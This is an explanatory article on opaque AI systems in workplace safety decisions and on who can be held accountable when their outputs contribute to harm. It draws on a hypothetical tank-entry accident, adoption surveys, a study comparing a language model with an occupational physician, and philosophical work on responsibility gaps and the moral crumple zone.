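# Black-box AI and accountability for safety decisions at work

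## What is a black-box AI system, and where does one inform safety decisions at work?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) now in workplaces fits that description. A safety manager enters the details of a job and receives a risk score; a company doctor uploads a worker's file and receives a paragraph on whether the worker can safely climb a pylon. Neither can trace the output to reasons, a condition usually called opacity. Opacity causes trouble when somebody acts on the output and a person gets hurt, because accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to people who can impose consequences. The supplier is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, usually an employer.

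### How a model learns

Older safety software follows rules that people wrote. A programmer enters a line such as "refuse entry if oxygen is below 19.5%", and anyone who wonders why the software refused entry can look up that line. John Danaher's *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes machine learning as a change from this top-down approach to a bottom-up one, in which the programmer supplies a few starting principles and a large set of examples, called training data, and the program develops its own rules from them.

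Take a model meant to predict injuries from records of past jobs. Each record holds some numbers about the job, say its duration (x₁), the height of the work (x₂) and the size of the crew (x₃), together with an outcome y, which is 1 if someone got hurt and 0 if nobody did. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

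p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here σ is the squeezing function and b is a constant. The weights start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the computer uses the formula to make a prediction p for each record and measures the error L between p and the actual outcome y. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction (w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size). After many passes through the records, the weights settle at values that fit the data well.

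A person can still interpret a model with three weights. A large positive weight on height, for example, means that greater height raises the predicted risk. A neural network, the design behind most current AI, arranges many of these sums in layers. Each layer's output passes through a non-linear step and becomes the next layer's input. Large networks have billions of weights. A single weight deep inside one has no meaning that a person could name, and its effect on the output depends on how the other weights transform the same input. Large language models, the systems that write text, are produced by the same cycle, except that they first learn to predict the next fragment of a text.

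Developers choose a neural network's architecture, learning procedure and training data, but they do not choose its weights. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) traces the network's opacity to this fact. Developers can usually print out every weight, but they cannot tell from the list why the network behaves as it does. Zednik adds that networks often represent abstract properties in ways that do not correspond to individual weights, so a list of weights may be the wrong level of description even for an expert.

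Not everything sold as AI is a black box. As Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, systems built from written rules are generally transparent, and small trained models can be too. For example, the three-weight formula above is machine learning, but a supervisor could check it with a calculator.

### Secrecy, skill and complexity

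Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, the standard account of where opacity comes from, distinguishes three sources that earlier writers had conflated: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the systems themselves.

Companies that keep a system secret usually say either that its workings are a trade secret or that people who knew them would game the system. The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that both reasons are sometimes good, but argue that courts and regulators should not take them at face value, since the same secrecy can hide bias or poor quality. In safety work, gaming is a real concern. A supervisor who learns which answers on a form lower the risk score can give those answers without making the job safer. But Cofone and Strandburg's reply, that disclosure can differ by audience, is persuasive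 here too. An auditor may be shown details that are withheld from competitors and from the people who fill in the form.

Even if a supplier published its source code, the system would remain opaque to most safety managers because they could not read the code. Danaher, following Burrell, suggests teaching more people to code and training journalists to explain code to others. An employer who has to buy a system next month would do better to hire someone who can already read the code.

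Complexity is the source of opacity that even experts cannot overcome. Burrell described it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation across a huge number of dimensions and human-scale reasoning; *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "cognitive mismatch". Wood and Rebera distinguish two forms. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand any part of it but never get through them all, or when the developer retrains the model so often that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, for instance because nobody can tell which elements of the finished program came from human instructions and which the machine learned statistically from data. Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a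 2022 analysis of how victims could prove their case, states that even a system's creators, with access to the source code, the trained weights and all the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision.

Writers who accept Burrell's list disagree about which item on it is easiest to fix. On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher ranks secrecy as the easiest, because legislators can change the laws that protect it, and complexity as the hardest, because the only fix is to build a different system. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) nearly reverses this order. It argues that secrecy can be hard to remove and is sometimes worth keeping, while software that explains its outputs can address both lack of skill and complexity. This second ranking depends on how good the explanations are.

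### Opaque to whom?

Zednik borrows a definition of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and not to another, even when both are looking at the same screen.

In a hypothetical case, a chemical plant buys a model that scores the risk of confined-space jobs (work inside tanks, pits and vessels) from 0 to 100. The supplier trained it on permits and incident records from other companies' sites. A supervisor enters the details of a tank-cleaning job and gets a score of 12. The plant's procedure allows entry for any score under 30, so the supervisor approves the job. When the worker disturbs the sludge at the bottom of the tank, it releases gas that overcomes him.

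Zednik uses a scheme from Tomsett and colleagues to sort the people around a system by role. Operators feed it inputs and receive outputs, executors make decisions informed by it, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, creators build it, and examiners audit or investigate it. The plant has someone in each role, plus an employer who does not fit neatly into any of them.

| Person | Role | What this person cannot see | Main source of the opacity |
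|---|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | Decision-subject | The score, the inputs, perhaps the fact that a model was involved | Secrecy: the employer could have told him |
| Supervisor | Operator and executor | Why the tank scored 12 and not 60 | Lack of skill, with the supplier's secrecy behind it |
| Employer | Deployer | Which records the model learned from, and how it does on tanks like this one | The supplier's secrecy, lack of skill |
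| Supplier | Creator | How the weights combined to produce 12 | Complexity |
| Accident investigator | Examiner | Any of the above, depending on access and records | All three |

Another group is the workers at other sites whose accidents are in the training records. Zednik calls people in this position data-subjects.

"We don't know why it scored 12" therefore means different things depending on who says it. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses "shallow opacity" for the worker's situation, where the organisation knows the reason or could find it out, but tells the worker only that the system decided. The organisation could remove this opacity by explaining the reason to the worker. When the supplier's own engineers cannot find the reason, Müller calls it standard or black-box opacity. He uses "deep opacity" for cases where even an expert's best efforts could not remove the opacity.

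Two problems make real workplaces worse than the table suggests. First, the employer may not know that staff are using AI. Occupational Health & Safety's *Unsanctioned AI Use Rising Among Global EHS Teams* (2026) reports that safety professionals increasingly turn to unofficial tools while their organisations struggle with data and governance. (EHS stands for environment, health and safety.) Second, examiners can lack the time to review a system even when they have the expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's list from algorithms to institutions, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees more than 1,250 devices and has more material than it can review. Sorting the devices by priority helps only partly, because some of them will still get little attention.

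### Unknown data and unexplained outputs

After the accident in the tank, an investigator would want to know, at a minimum, whether the model's training records included tanks with sludge that gives off gas, and how the model arrived at 12 for this tank. These questions call for different evidence and can have different answers, though people often treat them as a single question about a mysterious machine.

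The supplier could hand over a complete inventory of its training records and still be unable to explain the 12, because the system is too complex, and no court order will change that. A supplier could also sell a fully legible formula with three weights but refuse to say which accidents it used to set them. A court order might overcome that secrecy.

Cofone and Strandburg build on this separation. They think the importance of technical opacity is often overstated, because a supplier can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable algorithm, including the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices, usually without inviting gaming or hurting innovation. They are right that complexity does not excuse a supplier from disclosing facts about its data. Such facts could show the investigator that the tank was unlike anything in the training data, which is a strong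 reason not to have relied on the score. They could also show that the source sites rarely reported near misses, in which case the model would have learned their under-reporting; Müller argues more generally that a program reproduces whatever bias its data contain. They would not show which inputs produced the score of 12.

When an employer choosing a system asks about its training data, "it's a black box" is a poor answer. How much suppliers disclose about their data is a separate subject.

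### Where AI informs safety decisions

Two main kinds of AI inform safety decisions. Predictive models turn data into a score, a category or an alarm, as the model at the invented plant does. Language models turn documents and questions into text.

The most straightforward use of predictive AI is injury prediction. A model ranks jobs, sites or shifts by how likely somebody is to get hurt, and managers use the ranking to decide where to send inspectors or stop work. Camera systems use image classifiers to flag a missing helmet or a person standing too close to a forklift. In hospitals, alerts tell staff which patient to look at next. Müller describes how researchers analyzed continuous heart, oxygen, blood pressure and temperature readings from premature babies in intensive care and found patterns that came before potentially fatal conditions. Hospitals now run that analysis in real time.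 Such an alert is valuable because it arrives before any symptom, but this also means a nurse has nothing at the bedside to check it against.

Hazard assessment can take either form, and language models have made it easy, since anyone can ask one to list the dangers of a task. Risk & Insurance's *EHS Professionals Share How They Are Using AI to Make Workplaces Safer* describes a safety professional who asked an AI system about protecting chemical reactors from overpressure. He wanted data on rupture disks, which are membranes that burst at a set pressure, but the system gave him data on pressure relief valves, a different device. He recognized the error at once because he had decades of experience, but he worried about colleagues who had less.

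Occupational physicians, finally, judge whether a given worker is fit for a given job, and language models can draft that judgment too.

### How many organisations use it

The most recent figures come from an American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) survey of nearly 1,000 professionals, conducted between 6 July and 2 August 2026. Occupational Health & Safety's *ASSP Survey Finds AI Adoption Growing in Workplace Safety* (2026) reports that 86% placed their organisations in an "exploratory" or a "transformative" phase of AI use. Reported uses included report writing, training, incident analysis, predictive analytics and real-time alerts. As obstacles, 74% cited limited or early-stage investment, 62% data quality, and 59% the lack of a clear owner or priority. The 59% figure matters more for accountability than the 86% figure, because when a tool has no clear owner, no particular person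 is answerable for it.

The 86% includes companies whose use is only "exploratory", so it does not indicate saturation. EHS Today's *AI Adoption Accelerating in Workplace Safety* (2026) explains that this term covers companies that are only researching the technology or running pilots. Of the companies in the 86%, 66% had started within the past two years. In a February 2026 white paper, ASSP itself described most of its members as still exploring.

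Wolters Kluwer Enablon, which sells safety software, and the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, ran a larger survey that asked more directly about use. It questioned 1,053 people in safety, operations and risk management. *AI in Workplace Safety Moves Beyond Experimentation* (2026), published in Occupational Health & Safety, states that 20% reported extensive use across their safety programmes, 62% reported moderate or limited use, 16% were exploring or piloting, and 2% had neither use nor plans. The article appeared in November 2026, but the National Safety Council dates the survey to early 2026, so the results are already a little old for a field moving this fast.

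Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026) lists incident prediction and hazard identification among the activities where organisations already apply AI. In the same survey, 65% of respondents named over-reliance, or accepting wrong outputs they could have rejected, as a key risk. Fewer than half had digitised processes such as permit-to-work, the system of written authorisations that governs confined-space entry. A plant like the invented one, where a model scores permits, would be more digitised than most.

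Another software vendor, VelocityEHS, surveyed 1,008 safety professionals in March 2026, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*. EHS Today's *Safety Leaders Say They Trust AI-generated Insights* (2026) gives the main result in its title. Companies that sell AI tools have an interest in that result, and safety leaders' trust does not show that the tools are trustworthy.

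All these surveys record what safety staff report about their own organisations. "Moderate or limited use" covers both a firm where AI drafts training slides and one where it decides who enters a tank. The figures support the claim that AI is now common in safety departments, but they do not measure how many decisions depend on its output.

### What the research covers

On 2 November 2026, Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), a team largely from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and its partners, published *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, the broadest review so far of the dangers AI poses to workers. They searched eight databases for material from 2010 to August 2025, found 25,925 records and kept 216 sources. They sorted these under 14 kinds of potential hazard, ranging from physical injury and work intensification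 to surveillance, loss of skills and job loss. The lead author had drawn up the 14 categories beforehand, and the search neither added nor removed any. This gives the categories only limited support, because a search that includes opinion pieces and blogs as well as experiments will find some support for almost any category.

Schulte and colleagues call the science "in its infancy" and the hazards "potential" because most of the research shows associations rather than causes. Of the 216 sources, 89 are primary research, most of which collected data at a single point in time. Physical trauma, the category closest to the tank accident, has 27 sources, 11 of them primary.

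Across EU member states in 2021, the share of businesses using AI correlated strongly with the rate of workplace accidents (r = 0.717). A correlation between countries cannot show that AI caused any of those accidents, because countries with more AI may also record accidents more completely or have a different mix of industries.

The review also reports two arguments that bear directly on opaque systems. AI may be prone to malfunction when its inputs differ from its training data, and accident risk may rise when responsibility for protecting workers becomes diffuse. Both arguments are plausible and fit the invented plant fairly well. Fewer than half of the sources proposed any remedies, and almost no one had tested one. Schulte and colleagues left out work that dealt only with applying AI in safety practice, so their review cannot be used to judge whether an AI hazard assessment is any good.

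### A language model against a company doctor

In a small study, *Application of large language models as decision support tools*, Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026) compared the "Deep Research" module of Perplexity Pro, a commercial AI product, with an occupational physician who had more than 20 years' experience. The study took place at an Italian site of a multinational company that builds and maintains electrical networks. Of about 200 employees, 134 met the study's criteria, all of them men.

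On fitness for work the two agreed about every single worker: 96 fit, 27 fit with limitations such as no work above two metres, and 11 fit with prescriptions, which here meant more frequent check-ups. Vella and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 1.00. Kappa corrects the observed agreement p₀ for the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two raters who assigned these verdicts at random in the same proportions would agree on about 56% of the workers, so perfect agreement is well above what chance would produce.

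The result is also suspiciously good, since doctors rarely agree perfectly with each other. The study did not measure how far several independent physicians would have agreed about these men. The model used the workers' occupational health records from a company where this physician had run health surveillance for over three years. Vella and colleagues say they removed identities from the files but do not mention removing earlier verdicts or restrictions. If those were still there, the model may have done little more than repeat them. Two of the study's authors also took part in the clinical discussions behind the physician's assessments. Nobody in the group was unfit for work, so the study never tested that verdict, which has the gravest consequences.

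The lists of hazards are more informative because the two diverged there. Average agreement across eight job roles was 93%. The table shows the hazards and recommended health checks that only the physician listed.

| Job role | Workers | Agreement on hazards | Hazards only the physician listed | Health checks only the physician listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 43 | 93% | Climate and other physical agents | Alcohol, tetanus antibodies |
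| Construction worker | 28 | 94% | Climate and other physical agents | Alcohol, tetanus antibodies |
| Heavy vehicle driver | 32 | 87.5% | Climate and other physical agents; liability for third parties' safety | Drugs, tetanus antibodies |
| Warehouse worker | 1 | 86% | Liability for third parties' safety | Drugs |
| Mechanic | 20 | 93% | Climate and other physical agents | Tetanus antibodies |
| Technical manager | 5 | 92% | Climate and other physical agents | Tetanus antibodies |
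| Area manager or line supervisor | 3 | 100% | None | None |
| Administrative employee | 2 | 100% | None | None |

Vella and colleagues attribute the differences to regulatory interpretation and context "rather than omission of clinically relevant evaluations". That explanation is too generous, because the alcohol and drug checks the physician wanted exist to prevent deaths. The alcohol checks were for electricians and construction workers, because they work more than two metres up, and the drug screening was for people who drive heavy vehicles. For 129 of the 134 men, the physician's plan included at least one check missing from the model's plan.

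When given the company's existing risk assessment, the model also identified problems that a good safety consultant would have raised. The document contained no measurements of noise or vibration, had no schedule for updates, and relied on protective equipment where ventilation or other engineering controls should have come first.

The model produced its list without a site visit, which Vella and colleagues name as a limit of their study. The physician had inspected the offices and construction sites and knew the national rules on screening. The study does not show why the model left out the alcohol and drug checks. The Italian rules may have been missing from its training data, or the model may have been trained on them and still omitted the checks. A physician who relied on the product could not tell which of these had happened.

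## Why does opacity make it hard to hold anyone to account?

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Many writers on algorithms have since adopted this definition. It is narrower than the everyday meaning, since people who ask who is accountable for an accident may want to know who caused it, who will pay for it or who deserves punishment.

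Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits a chemical plant well enough. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a labour inspector, a court or a journalist. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can report to a parliament that can. But if no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum, so an employer could publish everything it knows about its scoring model without being accountable to anyone.

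### The tank accident, step by step

In the invented accident, the supervisor relied on a score of 12 when letting a worker into the tank. A labour inspector now wants to know what happened.

If the supervisor had decided without software, he might have told the inspector what the tank used to hold, what the air test showed and why he thought the residue was harmless. The inspector could check each claim and would probably find that one was wrong. With the model, the supervisor says that the score was 12 and the procedure allows entry under 30, which is true but leaves the inspector almost nothing to check.

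The employer can explain more, because people at the plant chose the product, set the threshold at 30, and decided whether to try the model on past jobs before relying on it. The model's complexity is no excuse for failing to explain those decisions. But the employer may be unable to explain why it thought the model suited tanks like this one if the supplier never disclosed which records the model was trained on. The supplier can describe those records and its own tests, but it cannot explain why the model produced the 12.

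Opacity makes an inspector's follow-up questions hard to answer. The inspector asks whether anyone considered that the sludge might release gas. The supervisor does not know whether the model accounted for residue and may have assumed that it did. The employer passes the question to the supplier, which can refuse to answer by citing trade secrecy or can honestly reply that it does not know.

The inspector has to tell fault from bad luck. Jobs that deserve a low score still go wrong occasionally, so one accident does not prove that the score of 12 was wrong. If the inspector could see that the model had ignored the residue, the product would look defective. If the inspector cannot see how the model reached its score, they have to rely on its results over many similar jobs, if anyone kept them.

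Consequences then tend to follow the evidence. There is a signature on the permit, and it belongs to the supervisor.

The others owe the injured worker an explanation, but he can only demand one about things he knows of. If nobody told him that a model had scored the job, he will not ask about it. He may also have to account for his own actions. Someone will want to know how he disturbed the sludge, and investigators can cross-examine him, which they cannot do with the model.

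Opacity prevents people from explaining the score, but they can still justify their own conduct, which is what Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Here, that conduct consists of buying the model, setting the threshold and approving the entry. However, a good reason for relying on the score must include some evidence that it was reliable, and the plant depends on its supplier for that evidence.

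### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Four ideas run together in arguments about AI accidents.

| Idea | What it settles | In the tank accident |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm | Supervisor, employer, supplier and, by disturbing the sludge, the worker |
| Blame | Who contributed through some fault | Depends on what each of them knew or should have found out |
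| Liability | Who must compensate or face a legal penalty | A matter for the law, which can make an employer pay without fault |
| Accountability | Who must explain what, to whom, with something at stake | Supervisor to employer, employer to inspector, supplier to customer and court |

Accountability for a decision can be separate from liability or blame. An insurer may compensate a worker without anyone explaining the decision to him. Accountability can also work without anyone being blamed, as when a supervisor explains a decision fully and the inspector finds no fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay obscures other useful parts of responsibility, including answerability.

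The confusion extends to engineering. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) found that writers use "accountability" to mean liability, responsibility or transparency, and that some technical work tries to measure it as reliability or replicability. But even when a highly reliable model fails, there may be nobody answerable for the failure. Bagave and colleagues conclude that explanation software can help with accountability but can't provide it alone. This fits the tank case, where much of what remains unexplained is about the threshold and the purchase.

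### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it. One was the "problem of many hands", a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and extended it to machine learning.

Nissenbaum's argument starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Its second premise is that no single person makes all the decisions when an organisation develops software. Separate teams write separate parts, those parts rely on other companies' software, and the hardware can fail too. When harm occurs, Nissenbaum wrote, its most visible causes "do not converge with its locus of decision making".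 It is then hard to find anyone who clearly meets both of Feinberg's conditions, and nobody accepts the blame.

Machine learning increases the number of people whose choices shape a decision. Someone decides what the model should predict, and others collect the records, choose the type of model, train many versions, pick the one with the best test results and monitor it after release. Many builders also start from a model that another company has trained. At the plant's supplier, one employee might have left the type of residue off the input form, while another accepted records from sites that rarely reported near misses. A manager at the plant then set the threshold at 30. Any of these choices might have been decisive, and nobody can tell from the model's weights which one was.

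Bridges and aircraft are also the work of many people, and investigators often do find out why they failed. Cooper and colleagues are fairly optimistic about tracing harm through borrowed components, which they describe as a technical challenge that people can address. They also point out that an accountable actor need not be the person directly at fault. Organisations can designate someone based on their position or ability to explain. Designating someone is the best answer to the problem of many hands, because the plant can do it before issuing any permits and without understanding the model's weights.

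One of Nissenbaum's other barriers is developers' long-standing habit of excusing errors as "bugs" that no one could have prevented. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every trained model has an error rate. In their example, the developers of a skin-cancer detector with 94% expected accuracy can describe any missed cancer as one of the mistakes they predicted. The plant's supplier could say the same about the 12. But if the supplier knew the error rate before the sale, somebody decided it was acceptable for confined-space entry, and the inspector can ask that person why.

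The remaining barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it has no intentions and cannot be held responsible.

### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands is mostly that it is hard to locate the fault. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), makes the more radical claim that with learning machines there may be no fault at all.

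1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
3. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from examples and from its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it.
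4. Humans often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society is not going to do without these machines.

It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of harms. Matthias illustrates the older rule with a candle. If it burns normally and the house catches fire, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour fits neither case, because the building's owner ran it properly and the manufacturer could not have foreseen what it would learn from that building's traffic.

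This argument may apply less well to the tank, because Matthias's best examples, including the lift, keep learning after the sale. If the plant's model stopped learning when its training ended, the supplier could have tested the exact version that later produced the 12, so the third premise is weaker here. It still has some force, because Matthias also observes that nobody can look inside a neural network and see what information is missing from it, and the plant's model may be missing the danger of sludge.

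The fourth premise does not hold. Matthias discusses a program that detects lung cancer and rejects the suggestion that an expert should verify its diagnoses, because hospitals would use it where no expert is available. But a chemical plant has safety staff, and one of them could have found out what was in the sludge.

Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn customers of the dangers, but calls this "a different point". In a workplace accident it is nearly the main point, because an inspector will care more about whether the supplier warned the plant that such scores could be badly wrong than about whether it could have predicted this score of 12.

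### The sceptics' replies

In a 2021 article, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees holding people responsible as a flexible process that includes practices such as attributing an act to someone, demanding reasons and imposing sanctions. These practices have always adapted to new circumstances, and Tigard thinks they can adapt to AI. Peter Königs argues in a 2022 article that people who believe in the gap have not made clear when gaps occur, which they must do without finding gaps where someone is obviously responsible. Königs adds that they have not shown why a gap would be so bad.

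The tank accident supports Tigard on the main issue. The inspector can demand reasons from the supervisor, order the employer to stop using the threshold and ask the supplier for its test results. If anything, too many people are responsible. Tigard's view is less convincing when it extends to the technology itself. The supplier can and probably should retrain the model after the accident, but that repair doesn't give the worker an explanation or impose a consequence on anyone.

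Königs's first challenge is also persuasive. If a manager rolled a die to decide whether to send workers into tanks, no one would excuse the manager on the grounds that the die was unpredictable, because the manager chose to rely on it. A model with good test results is a much better basis for the decision than a die, so the evidence the employer had when it chose the model matters a great deal.

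The second challenge is harder to accept in safety work, because explanations help prevent the next accident. Insurance can look after an injured worker whom nobody wronged, but if no one has to justify the threshold of 30, it will probably be unchanged when the next crew enters a tank.

Part of the dispute comes from using one word for several losses. Santoni de Sio (2021), writing with Giulio Mecacci, separates four gaps:

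- **Culpability:** nobody is fairly to blame.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own part in what happened.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and run a system do not see preventing harm as their job.

There is little or no gap in culpability at the plant. There is a gap in moral accountability, because the supervisor cannot give a reason of his own for thinking the tank was safe. The worker's injury may have resulted from a gap in active responsibility, if the supervisor assumed that the model covered residues while the supplier assumed that the supervisor would.

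Regulators already act as the sceptics would predict. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer. According to SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?*, the company had used AI to create specifications, procedures and production records and had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance. The agency held the company to account without needing to know how the AI worked. This was an easy case because anyone qualified could have found the mistakes by reading the documents. No one could check a bare score of 12 that way. Still, the CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, asks in its guidance for clear lines of responsibility even when people cannot easily interpret a system's decisions.

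### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more about who gets blamed for a failure than about nobody being blamed. In a 2019 article, Elish described the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to a failure in an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The usual modern example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver of Uber's self-driving test car but not the company.

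Elish's argument rests on two premises. The first is that automation spreads control over a situation among designers, managers and machines, while the human at the end of the chain keeps the formal authority. The second is that people who judge accidents give most weight to the action they can see. Opacity strengthens the second premise, because a signed permit is much easier to understand than a neural network.

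An essay on AIhub argues that Elish's idea leaves out what happens before the failure. The same humans continually correct the system's mistakes, and other people credit the AI for the resulting reliability. At the plant, the supervisor may have ignored a dozen absurdly low scores during the year. If nobody recorded this, management saw a model with a clean record, and people will ask him only about the score he accepted.

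Sometimes the person blamed is at fault rather than a crumple zone. If the supervisor knew about the sludge, or had been told to inspect every tank and skipped this one, the blame is his. Work on "meaningful human control", an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, offers a rough test. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) says that such control requires people to understand how a system reaches its decisions and to have an effective way to intervene. The supervisor could not understand how the system reached its score of 12. He was formally able to refuse the permit, but whether he could have done so in practice depends on how the plant treats a supervisor who delays a job that scored well below the limit.

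### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) studied that kind of pressure in *From Tool to Agent*. They interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI in their jobs: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose schedules, hiring decisions or allocations came from software. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half, and participants demonstrated the system they used.

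The doctors treated AI as an assistant, made the final decision themselves and answered for it. At the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. Lee and colleagues call these employees "explainers-of-record", the people through whom an institution answers for an AI decision. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances. The software approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the customer that he didn't know and was sorry. Two others had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed a medical problem or a natural disaster, but the software gave these employees little way to record such circumstances or change the result.

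In the third group, following the AI's output became what everyone expected. A recruiting director could accept a recommendation without defending it, but had to defend a rejection to colleagues: "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes after the authority to decide them has moved partly or wholly to the AI. Job titles can easily hide this asymmetry. The supervisor at the tank signs the permit, so formally the model assists him. In practice, the threshold of 30 makes entry the default, and he would have to justify refusing a job that scored 12. He is then blamed as if he had full authority over the decision, even though most of it had moved to the model.

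The study is good evidence that this arrangement exists and shows how it feels from inside, but it cannot show how common it is. Each role came almost entirely from one industry, so some of what Lee and colleagues attribute to the AI's role may be due to banking itself. They did not interview customers or the managers who had chosen the systems, and none of the 16 interviewees did safety work. They point to another 2026 study, by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues, in which frontline supervisors bore accountability for outcomes they could neither fully understand nor contest.

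One radiologist wanted a system that would warn him when a scan did not match the data it had learned from. The same kind of warning could have helped the tank supervisor, without anyone having to explain the score.

### Whom workers blame

The most direct evidence from safety work comes from a September 2026 survey of 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It was run by TRADESAFE, a US company that sells safety equipment. Alarming findings about safety bring such a company publicity, so the results call for some caution. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the survey.

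Only 18% of respondents said that their workplace had a formal policy on who answers for mistakes in safety material written with AI's help. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports that the other 82% said there was no such policy. This overstates the finding, because workers who did not report a policy may not have known of one. The distinction matters less for accountability, since a policy that staff have never heard of will not help them find the responsible person.

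Of the 399 respondents who could see how their organisation produces safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. Respondents in different jobs gave very different answers about whether the documents were independently reviewed before use.

| Respondents | Share reporting independent review of AI drafts |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
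| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Part of the gap between leaders and frontline workers could exist because workers don't know about checks that may take place out of their sight. Only 31% of frontline workers said they could see how safety documents are produced, compared with 76% of leaders. The respondents also presumably came from many different firms, so the table does not show leaders and staff disagreeing about the same document. The 23% figure for safety professionals is more worrying, although it comes from a small group, because they are the people one would expect to do the reviewing.

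More than a third of respondents (36%) had seen AI-written safety documents that were out of date, vague or incomplete. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss (11%), while 3% reported a serious injury. These figures rely on workers' own judgments about what caused these outcomes, and several respondents could have been describing the same incident.

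TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment in which it showed respondents a safety procedure containing a mistake. It randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. When an unreviewed AI draft had caused a serious injury, 56% of respondents blamed the company's leaders or the safety department (28% each), compared with 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed AI draft.

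If the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 171 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them is about ten percentage points. The drop from 56% to 39% is larger than that, so review probably made people less inclined to blame leaders. The seven-point difference between an unreviewed AI draft and a human-written procedure could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that people blame leaders more because AI was involved.

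Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the unreviewed document, but this is weak evidence against the theory of the moral crumple zone. Elish is concerned with what employers, prosecutors and the press do after a real accident, and workers imagining one are likely to sympathise with the employee. More than a quarter blamed the safety department, which may itself have had little say in whether the company used AI. Respondents blamed the leadership less when there had been a review, and may have shifted some of that blame to the reviewer.

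A written procedure is also far less opaque than a score. A competent electrician can read an AI-drafted lockout procedure and notice a missing step without knowing anything about the model. TRADESAFE mainly measured a lack of ownership, which employers can fix now. Herbert Post, the company's vice president, wants a named person to sign each procedure and answer for it. That is sensible advice for documents, but a signature on a score like the 12 is much less useful unless the signer also has the supplier's test results, the time to look at the tank and the authority to stop the job.

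## What can an employer find out about the data a system learned from?

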